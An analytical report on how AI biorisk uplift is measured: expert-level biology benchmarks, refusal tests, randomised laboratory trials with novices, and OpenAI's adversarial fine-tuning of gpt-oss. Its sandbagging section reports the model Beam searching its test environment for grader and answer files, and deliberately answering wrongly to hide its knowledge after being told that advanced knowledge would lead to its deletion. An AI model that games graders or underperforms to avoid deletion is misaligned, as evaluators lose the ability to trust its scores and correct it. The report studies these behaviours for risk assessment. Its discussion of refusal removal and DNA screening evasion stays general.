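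The open models were not far behind a leading closed one. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 per cent on the pathogen test, 56.2 per cent on molecular biology and 53.2 per cent on WCB when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. The settings and test versions may have differed, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a difference between the models.

Beam did less well as an agent. Reflection used two of the three ABC-Bench tasks, each with ten DNA sequences, and Beam ranked eleventh of the 13 models on both. On fragment design, it passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed. On screening evasion, it scored 27.9 per cent on average, while Kimi K3 led with 46.2 per cent.

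### What it means to beat the experts

Once a model scores above the experts on a test, its developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. But a high score doesn't make the model dangerous. The typical expert scored below 31 per cent on the pathogen test and can still do the laboratory work, while a model that scores 61 per cent can't do any of it without a person or a machine. The test doesn't involve novices, so it doesn't show whether the model's knowledge would get one through that work.

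Even extensive testing may not rule out danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company couldn't confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic warned that clear answers might soon be "difficult or impossible" to get.

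Models surpassed experts on biology benchmarks some time ago. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks and found that scores improved dramatically. SecureBio now keeps a public dashboard of models' scores on its tests, partly to detect when the tests saturate, meaning they stop distinguishing between models.

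A test usually becomes unable to rule out danger before it saturates. Until it saturates, it can still rank models, which is useful to a developer making the marginal claim, but it no longer supports the absolute claim. The pathogen test may be close to saturation for open-weight models, since the top five score within a point of each other even though each still gets about 40 per cent of the questions wrong. The questions they miss may be very hard, or some of the official answers may be open to dispute. *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, by Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group until 2026, reports that the group found scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics.

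### Between a score and real help

Reflection's virology score excludes the 172 questions that require images, out of 279 in the updated version of the test. People in a laboratory often have to judge by eye whether something has worked, so Beam's 52 per cent is weak evidence of how well a model could help with that. An attacker could also use a second model to interpret images.

The human references are less uniform than the table suggests. For the pathogen and molecular biology tests, SecureBio gave experts questions matched to their own specialities, while the models had to answer every question. The matching presumably raised the human scores, which makes the models' lead more impressive. The reference for these tests is above the median expert's score. On WCB, the reference is above the experts' mean score, and on the virology questions it is the experts' own score.

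ABC-Bench probably errs in the opposite direction, because its biologists had to write code for jobs they would normally do by hand or with a design tool, and some lost marks through programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues accept that this may have understated the experts' abilities. Beam's result on fragment design also isn't comparable with the biologists' 33 per cent, because Reflection gave no partial credit.

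AI graders add another uncertainty. For WCB and screening evasion, Reflection used a jury of three models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. All three were among the 13 models being compared, so each helped grade its own answers. The jurors had rubrics, and no single juror could decide a result. But on screening evasion, Beam often proposed approaches that the rubric didn't cover, and it received little or no credit for them. Those approaches may well have been useless, but nobody tested them by ordering DNA. Liu and colleagues recommend that programs, rather than AI models, check such answers wherever possible.

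With only ten sequences per task, the agentic results are imprecise, and averages can understate what a model does at its best. Beam solved each of the ten fragment-design problems at least once in three attempts. On screening evasion it averaged 27.9 per cent and ranked eleventh, but counting only the best of three attempts at each sequence raised its score to 51.6 per cent and its rank to fifth. The best-of-three score may matter more to someone who can try repeatedly, provided they can tell which attempt was good.

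Refusals can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, and didn't report how many there were. It did report the rate for WCB, where Beam refused 4.9 per cent of the time. Leaving those refusals out raises Beam's score from 37.9 to 39.8 per cent. The correction can be much larger for other models. Claude Opus 4, a closed model, refused more than 90 per cent of the questions when SecureBio gave it the pathogen test. Leaving refusals out is only a rough substitute for testing a version of the model that answers everything, because the refused questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

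Question-based tests also leave out the user and the laboratory. A benchmark question includes the facts needed to answer it, but a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts to mention. Donoughe warns that measuring a model on its own can be misleading, because scientists and models increasingly work together and influence each other. He expects that even controlled studies of people using models will overestimate performance in some ways and badly underestimate it in others.

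### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, in which a model hides some of its ability, matters when a developer is reassured by a low score, such as Beam's 27.9 per cent on screening evasion. It hardly matters for the four question tests, because a model that outscores the experts has done so even if it hid some of its ability.

Reflection examined the records of the agentic tests for signs that models were thinking about the evaluation. Several discussed how a grader might judge their work. Beam was among the most active, searching its working environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. None of the models found anything that helped. The searches suggest that Beam suspected it was being tested, but it seems more likely to have been trying to score well than to fail on purpose. Reflection attributes Beam's low score to inconsistency in choosing and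 carrying out strategies.

A separate experiment shows that Beam can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when it has a reason to. Reflection told models that having advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion, then compared their answers with those they gave without the warning. Beam gave wrong answers to hide its knowledge often enough for the researchers to study the behaviour, while a comparison model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did not do so often enough. Another AI model monitoring Beam detected its deception with high accuracy. Testers should therefore look for signs of sandbagging before accepting a low score, although the experiment is not evidence that Beam held back on the biology tests.

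Testers can also check a model's output for remarks that it is being tested. In most of Reflection's tests of safety behaviour, such remarks were about as common in Beam's output as in its responses to ordinary users' prompts. But Reflection points out that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Fine-tuning on examples of success, the check described earlier, doesn't depend on such remarks.

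### Refusal tests

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents another SecureBio benchmark, which measures whether a model will answer a request. Its 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists, include 398 requests that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 harmless questions that it should answer. Among the 52 models tested, refusal rates on the 398 requests ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the open-weight models were in the lower half of that range.

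In Reflection's comparison, Beam refused 64.6 per cent of the prompts that it should have refused. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 77.1 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3 per cent. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9 per cent. Beam also answered 97.2 per cent of the harmless questions. But BioTIER doesn't include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying.

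A BioTIER score describes only the model as published. If attackers fine-tune away its refusals, a model that refused every prompt on the benchmark could help them as much as one that refused none. Marshall and colleagues say the score measures refusal policy, not uplift, because a model may answer a dangerous question incorrectly. Attackers may not even need to alter a model, since the published version of DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts.

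The result also depends on how testers run the benchmark. Marshall and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B refused 47.1 per cent of the dangerous prompts, 14 percentage points less than in Reflection's test. OpenAI had published the weights long before either test, so the difference presumably comes from the settings, the graders or the software used to run the model.

Closed models' scores can also change because of filters outside the model, which downloaded weights don't include. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro twice, a few weeks apart, and its refusal rate rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent. Almost all the refusals in the second test came from such filters, whereas none had in the first.

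### The case for harder tests

Researchers have responded to models that beat the experts by writing harder tests. OpenAI's LifeSciBench has 750 research tasks written by working scientists, with 19,020 grading criteria. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an agent must reproduce a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. Models are already doing well on it, and GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded the published results in some cases.

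Donoughe proposes testing models beyond the abilities of any expert by asking them to predict the results of new experiments. The experiment provides the correct answer, so the question writers' knowledge no longer limits how hard the test can be. Such tests could show how far models have surpassed experts, which existing tests increasingly can't. Donoughe concedes that this approach won't work for judging new ideas or theories, whose value may take a long time to become clear.

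Making a test harder by asking more specialised questions makes it less useful for proving that a model is harmless. A failure supports the inability argument only if an attacker needs the ability being tested, and an attacker is less likely to need more specialised knowledge. PhD-level biologists average less than 14 per cent on WCB, yet many of them could presumably carry out difficult laboratory work. A model could fail WCB completely and still know enough to help someone make a known pathogen. A better test for this purpose would be hard because it is long and practical, such as a simulated project in which the model has to help an inexperienced user get past one mistake after another.

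Even a test with a simulated user would be a proxy, because the simulated user makes only the mistakes its designers thought of. How well the test works as a proxy depends partly on how much laboratory skill people can put into words. A sceptic would say that benchmarks test the biology that is easy to write down and miss the part that stops novices. Donoughe thinks scientists overestimate how hard it is to write their knowledge down, though he considers the importance of tacit knowledge an open empirical question. If he is right, high scores on troubleshooting questions are more worrying than the sceptic supposes. To find out, researchers have to compare how people perform in a laboratory with and without a model.

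## Trials with human participants

To measure uplift directly, researchers randomly choose which volunteers get the model and give the rest only the internet. Both groups attempt the same proxy task, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model. Random assignment should make the groups roughly equal in talent, patience and prior knowledge, so if one group does much better, the model is probably the reason. The internet-only group provides the baseline for the absolute claim.

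### From written plans to laboratory work

The early trials tested only written plans and answers. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people with mixed levels of expertise plan a biological attack. Plans written with a language model were not significantly better than plans written without one, though the participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a similar exercise with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. It used a version of GPT-4 with weaker guardrails. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

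Those models are long out of date, so the two results are now mostly of historical interest. Developers still run planning studies, as Reflection did for Beam, because these studies are much quicker than laboratory work. But a participant can copy much of a written plan from the model, and the study doesn't test whether the plan would work.

In the laboratory pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Those with an AI model did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and wrong answers from the model sometimes delayed them. A study this small was very unlikely to reach a firm result. If ten people are split evenly and three succeed with the model while none succeed without it, a standard one-sided test gives an 8 per cent probability that chance alone would produce a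 difference at least that large. Getting below 5 per cent would take four successes against none.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

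Participants worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. These tasks imitate the main steps in making a virus from its published genetic sequence. To avoid anyone building something dangerous, the researchers chose a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own and kept the tasks separate. Participants also did a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

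The staff taught only laboratory safety. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and the companies' safety classifiers were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random draw. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums but couldn't post questions, and software blocked AI tools. (Four of its 76 members later admitted to using AI occasionally. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions.)

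Active Site's trial had more safeguards against bias than most AI evaluations. Active Site registered its main measure of success, completion of all three core tasks, in advance. Couriers shuffled the samples from the two groups before the scientists assessed them, and the researchers counted people who dropped out as failures. After the trial ended, the researchers lowered the standard for virus production because they had given participants too little material to meet the original one, but they did so before they knew which results belonged to which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, provided some of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the trial's design.

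### What the trial found

Four people with AI models completed the core sequence, and five people without them did.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | +4.2 (−8.6 to +16.9) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | +13.6 (−1.8 to +28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to +9.2) |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | +6.3 (−5.2 to +17.8) |
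| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 (−5.6 to +13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the core sequence, Hong and colleagues report a *P* value of 0.759, which means that if the models made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about three times in four.

With so few successes, both rates are very uncertain, so this result isn't evidence that the models made no difference. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate between about 2.0 and 12.6 per cent, and five among 76 with a rate between about 2.8 and 14.5 per cent. Combining the two ranges by Newcombe's method, which the researchers used, gives the interval in the last row. It extends from a decrease of almost ten percentage points with the models to an increase of almost seven, which would slightly more than double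 the internet group's 6.6 per cent.

Strictly speaking, the trial passes the non-inferiority test described earlier, with a doubling (6.6 points) as the margin and a 5 per cent risk of error in one direction. On that slightly looser standard, the upper limit of the increase is about 5.4 points. But if one more person in the AI group had finished, the limit would have been about 7.0 points and the trial would have failed. Nobody set the 6.6-point margin in advance, and it comes from the internet group's result, which is itself uncertain. As a ratio, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it includes a doubling. A trial of this size is far too small to rule out a rise of one or two points.

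The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly a rise from 6.6 to 12.3 per cent. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect many people had expected, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

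### Signs of a smaller benefit

The rest of the data suggests that the models helped a little. People with AI models finished growing their cells about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5 per cent of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but it deserves some caution because the researchers made many comparisons and did not correct for that. When they divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each step, except the last step of molecular cloning.

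Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that the effect is positive is about 85 per cent. This analysis uses much more of the data than the main result does, but it carries less weight than one planned beforehand, because the researchers chose it after they knew how few people had finished.

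The statistical model estimates that AI made participants 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence of three tasks, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Its estimate for a typical task is 1.42. Multiplying that figure across three tasks would give nearly three, but this overstates the estimated effect on the core sequence because the AI group did no better at molecular cloning and the tasks aren't independent.

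A developer can fairly cite these results as evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but not as proof that the models gave no meaningful help. The best single estimate is that the models helped modestly, and the range around that estimate includes the possibility that they more than doubled the success rate.

### Large gains at a computer

Another study of novices, also from February 2026, reported a seemingly opposite result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave participants eight sets of computer-based problems, including the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests described in the previous section. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. The study's models were similar to Active Site's: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

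The paper's main result is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87, which it reports as novices with AI models being 4.16 times as accurate. Someone who is right 5 per cent of the time has odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18 per cent. Accuracy in the study rose from roughly 5 per cent to just over 17, which is about three and a half times as high. This is still a large gain, and even the lower end of the interval would be substantial.

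On the pathogen test, novices scored 10.4 per cent without AI and 41.3 per cent with it, while experts using the internet scored 31 per cent. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while the experts scored 22.2 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores. On the molecular biology test, they still scored higher than novices with AI, at 32.5 per cent against 25.3 per cent.

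On one long virology problem, the AI group did no better than the group without AI, scoring 53.4 per cent against 58.2. The researchers had given every participant the published paper on which the problem was based, so people without a model already had the most useful source. This suggests that models help partly by finding the right source, and that an attacker who already has it may gain less. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem.

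The study has several weaknesses. Only 57 people took part. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered all the question sets, switching between using AI and not using it. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but the researchers alternated the two conditions in a fixed order rather than at random, and asking more questions doesn't make up for having only ten people. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form problems, usually one each. Participants also knew whether they had the models, which may have affected how hard they tried. These flaws are unlikely to explain all of such a large effect, but its exact size is less certain than the interval implies.

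### Why both results can be right

The obvious explanation is that a novice can submit a model's answer to a written question without understanding it. To grow living cells in a flask, the novice has to carry out the model's advice, notice when something looks wrong, and describe it well enough to get useful advice about what to do next.

The two studies also count success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, whereas the main result of the laboratory trial required people to succeed at three long tasks, two of which more than four-fifths of participants failed. A model can therefore improve performance on many steps without increasing the number of people who complete all three tasks. A fairer comparison is between the roughly 3.5-fold gain in accuracy at the computer and the estimated 1.42-fold gain on a typical laboratory task. The laboratory gain still looks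 smaller, but the two studies no longer seem to contradict each other.

Manual skill doesn't fully explain these results, though. The models helped Active Site's volunteers most with growing cells, which depends on clean technique and a trained eye, and least with molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces of DNA. Yet in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the biggest gain came in designing DNA fragments for assembly, where average scores rose from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent. That task was a programming exercise done by people who could code, whereas Active Site's volunteers mostly had to ask a chatbot and decide whether to believe its answers.

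### Wrong advice

The models gave participants many wrong answers. In the cloning task, Hong and colleagues found that models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended incorrect materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

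In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a more detailed account of the trial based on transcripts of participants' conversations with the models. They report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back. They also found that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

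How long the trial's reassuring result will last depends heavily on why the novices failed. If they failed because they were clumsy, a better chatbot wouldn't help much and the result might hold for years, but if the chatbot gave them misleading advice, the result could stop being true as soon as the chatbot improved. The pattern across tasks fits the second explanation fairly well. Participants could get good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and the AI group was furthest ahead on that task. For cloning, the advice was poor and the AI group had no advantage.

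More accurate advice would also make simply following a model's recommendations a better strategy for novices. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models did better on the written problems, presumably because the models' answers were better than their own. In the laboratory, deferring to a confidently stated mistake could ruin an attempt. A novice can't easily tell when the advice is wrong, but the risk of following it falls as errors become rarer.

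The transcripts show that the 2025 result may not hold for models that make fewer mistakes. They do not prove that 2026 models would give novices a large advantage, because the analysis compares advice, and even a person with perfect advice can contaminate a culture or misread an instruction. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like.

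SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published a week earlier. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that it is risky to rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected for a task that people usually learn from a mentor. But 88 per cent of that group failed to produce the virus, and 82 per cent failed at cloning. Inexperience did stop most people for eight weeks, although it's hard to say how much of that was due to a lack of skill and how much to a lack of good instructions.

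### Harmless substitutes for dangerous work

Nobody makes a weapon in any of these trials, which is an obvious objection to them. The virus in Active Site's trial is generally easier to make than influenza, and the researchers simplified the cloning. They also supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

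Some of these simplifications make the result more reassuring. Only about 6 per cent of novices could complete the easier version in a well-stocked laboratory, so presumably fewer would manage the real task in a garage. But the developer's claim is about how much the model helps rather than how often novices succeed. A model might help most with the parts that the trial left out, such as choosing suppliers, setting up a laboratory or adapting a method when the proper equipment isn't available. Or everyone might fail at the harder version, with or without AI, in which case the model would add nothing.

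Researchers can't settle this by having volunteers make something dangerous, but they could run trials of the omitted stages with harmless materials. They could also ask people to carry out a harmless project from beginning to end. Researchers then wouldn't have to assume that the stages are independent, but they would have even fewer successes to count, so they would need more people or more time.

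### Volunteers with a closing time

Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. They went home after four hours and weren't allowed to study the subject in the evenings. A terrorist could work for a year, ask strangers for help under a false pretext, and care far more about the outcome.

The results for people who kept coming partly test whether commitment made a difference. Among the 128 who met the attendance requirement, four of the 64 with AI finished the core tasks, as did five of the 64 without it. So the main result wasn't caused by bored volunteers dropping out of the AI group. But people who attend regularly aren't necessarily obsessed, and everyone had the same deadline.

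More time would presumably have let more people in both groups finish, but it is harder to predict whether the gap would have widened. The AI group was ahead at almost every intermediate step when the trial stopped, and Hong and colleagues point out that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. The internet group might still have caught up if the models mainly save time on things that a patient person can look up. A model that only saves time is less of a concern when an attacker is in no hurry, although it could still allow more attempts in a year.

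People may also get better at using the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, an obvious thing to try when an experiment looks wrong. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, suggests in his essay for METR that participants may be slow to learn how to get the most from AI, and that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Novices also seem to have underused the models in computer-based tests, where models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, models scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices using them scored 25.3 per cent.

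Practice with a model may not fully explain how much it helps. In the laboratory, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Heavy use may not help, or people may have used the models most when they were already struggling. A future trial could include people who have spent weeks learning to use the model for this kind of work, and measure how much better they do. Without such a group, a developer can't tell how much of a low result is due to the model and how much to users' inexperience.

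### Biologists instead of beginners

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific training. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army laboratory had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. People like these may need help with only one or two steps.

The best reason to study novices anyway is that they far outnumber trained biologists. If the very small fraction of people who want to cause mass death is the same in every profession, most of them will have no biology degree. A model that gave all of them a real chance of succeeding would be a new kind of danger. Novices are also easier to study, because it's simple to find 150 people who know so little that they are roughly comparable.

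But a model will probably be useful to a trained biologist before it is useful to someone with no laboratory experience, so anyone who waits for novices to succeed may notice the danger late. Active Site checked whether prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on participants' success at growing cells, and found no sign that it did. But the trial had excluded anyone with much experience, so this result is weak evidence about people with a degree and several years in a laboratory.

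Evidence about experts comes mostly from written exercises. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), biologists with doctorates who used the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task as those with only the internet. This result may overstate how much the model would help them in a laboratory, as written tests seem to do for novices. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares trained biologists with and without AI.

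A trial with expert biologists would be difficult but possible. Experts differ widely in what they know, which makes two small groups hard to compare. Researchers could instead have each biologist do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, in random order. Each biologist would then serve as their own baseline, so the trial would need fewer people. The tasks would have to be equally hard, and different enough that doing one didn't teach people how to do the other.

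### Results that arrive too late

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models. According to Righetti's essay for METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He thinks a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can organise such a project, is a bigger obstacle than money.

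Researchers can reuse parts of the work. Once they have a laboratory, tested tasks and a procedure for recruiting people, adding a group with another model costs relatively little. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear. The internet-only result gives researchers a rough idea of how often novices succeed without AI, which was one of the main things experts disagreed about, so they could plan later trials with a realistic success rate. Those trials would still need their own internet-only groups, because the volunteers and the internet both change.

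Open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones, so a trial of leading closed models could, in principle, also cover the open models that later catch up with them. By late 2026, a developer can no longer use Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models this way. When Zhang and colleagues ran models without human help on the pathogen test, the average score was 41.1 per cent. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison scored at least 48.3 per cent on it. The test settings may have differed, but a developer would struggle to claim that its model is no more capable than the ones Active Site tested.

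Participants in Active Site's trial also used the developers' original models, with only the external classifiers switched off. An attacker could train an open-weight model further in laboratory biology, so a trial of the original version may underestimate how much help the model can provide.

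## Fine-tuning a model for harm before releasing it

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a serious attacker may never use the version the developer published. The two versions can behave very differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the company's researchers trained it further, it scored higher than human experts. Wallace and colleagues published these results on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released the model. Their study is probably still the most thorough public attempt to find out what an attacker could make an open-weight model do.

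### Why the altered model is the one to test

In adversarial fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, testers train a model further to imitate what an attacker could do to its weights. This can remove the model's refusals, which exposes the knowledge already in the model, or make it better at dangerous tasks. Removing refusals takes few resources, and people have published "uncensored" copies of many open models. Making a model better at biology takes suitable data, a lot of computing power and some skill in training models.

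Most would-be attackers presumably lack the skill to fine-tune a model for harm. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says the company left adversarial fine-tuning out of its tests of an open-weight coding model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also accepts that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, but identifies highly motivated attackers as a concern.

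Meta's assumption is reasonable for a person working alone, but attackers don't have to alter the model themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential users into four groups, from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools to well-resourced actors with about as much money, data and expertise as a developer. A skilled team, even one that intends no harm, can strip out the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. So a developer has to consider the most capable altered version that anyone is willing to share, which may be far beyond what a typical attacker could make.

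Tse and his co-authors work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They call testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open-weight release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for such testing, but adds that it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously.

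### The attacker OpenAI imagined

Wallace and colleagues chose to imitate an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect biological data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of extra training on an existing one.

A seven-figure budget is generous for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4.2 million. An attacker with $1 million could afford about 24 per cent of the original computation, and one with $9 million could afford more than twice the original. (The $4.2 million excludes researchers, data and failed experiments, so developing the model cost much more.)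 But Wallace and colleagues don't report how much computing power they used, so the budget describes the attacker they had in mind rather than the experiment they ran.

They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to 0 per cent, and it still answered general science questions about as well as before. They then trained it to search the web while working on a problem and to answer biology questions, including some about mistakes in laboratory procedures. To avoid helping attackers, they published only a general description of the method and kept the altered weights private. This was sensible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly.

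Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. An attacker with a far smaller budget could probably do both, so the assumption of a rich attacker may matter less than it seems. It is less clear why the rest of the training added so little. The model may have had little further capability to bring out, or the training data may have been too limited to bring it out. Wallace and colleagues concede that their data were relatively small in scale and did not cover all the necessary skills.

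### What the altered model could do

The researchers compared the altered model with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025. They used a version of o3 without refusals, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. OpenAI's four internal biology tests gave these results:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert reference | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
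| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Details that usually only practitioners know | 63% or 80%, depending on the method | Between the two expert figures, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Corrections to published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Corrections to unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

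The one-point lead over o3 may be noise. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. When OpenAI ran the tacit-knowledge test on the final version, o3 scored highest.

The model's clearest weakness was debugging protocols, which means working out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The researchers noticed this early and created extra training material, but the model still didn't reach the expert level. This is one of the study's more reassuring results, because a novice who gets stuck in the laboratory needs this kind of help. The researchers also asked the model the same question many times and took its most common answer, but this didn't further improve its score on the tacit-knowledge test.

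SecureBio ran its own tests, including the pathogen, molecular biology and virology tests described earlier. Averaged across four of them, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design problems, agentic tasks and manual questioning. OpenAI says SecureBio found that gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". The results largely support the claim that the altered model was no better than o3.

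### From "no better than o3" to "below High"

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the company's High threshold in biology. Wallace and colleagues describe the official decision as a holistic one that takes in more than test scores, but their own evidence supports it through a comparison:

- On biology tests, the altered gpt-oss does no better than o3.
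- A model that does no better than o3 on these tests gives novices no more help than o3 does.
- o3 is below High.
- Therefore the altered gpt-oss is below High.

The experiment supports only the opening claim. As with other proxy tasks, test scores may not reflect how much a model would help in practice, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal scores may still differ in other ways, such as how often they make things up. Comparing two similar models on the same tests reduces this problem, since any flaw in a test probably affects both.

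The claim that o3 is below High comes from OpenAI's earlier classification of that model. If OpenAI had classified o3 as High, the same scores would have been evidence that an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to that level, or close to it. The fine-tuning experiment cannot show which classification is right.

o3 seems to have been a close call. METR, which reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the High threshold because it had beaten the expert reference on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT agent as High less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. If OpenAI classified both o3 and ChatGPT agent correctly, the threshold lay between two products it launched within a few months of each other, which leaves little room for error.

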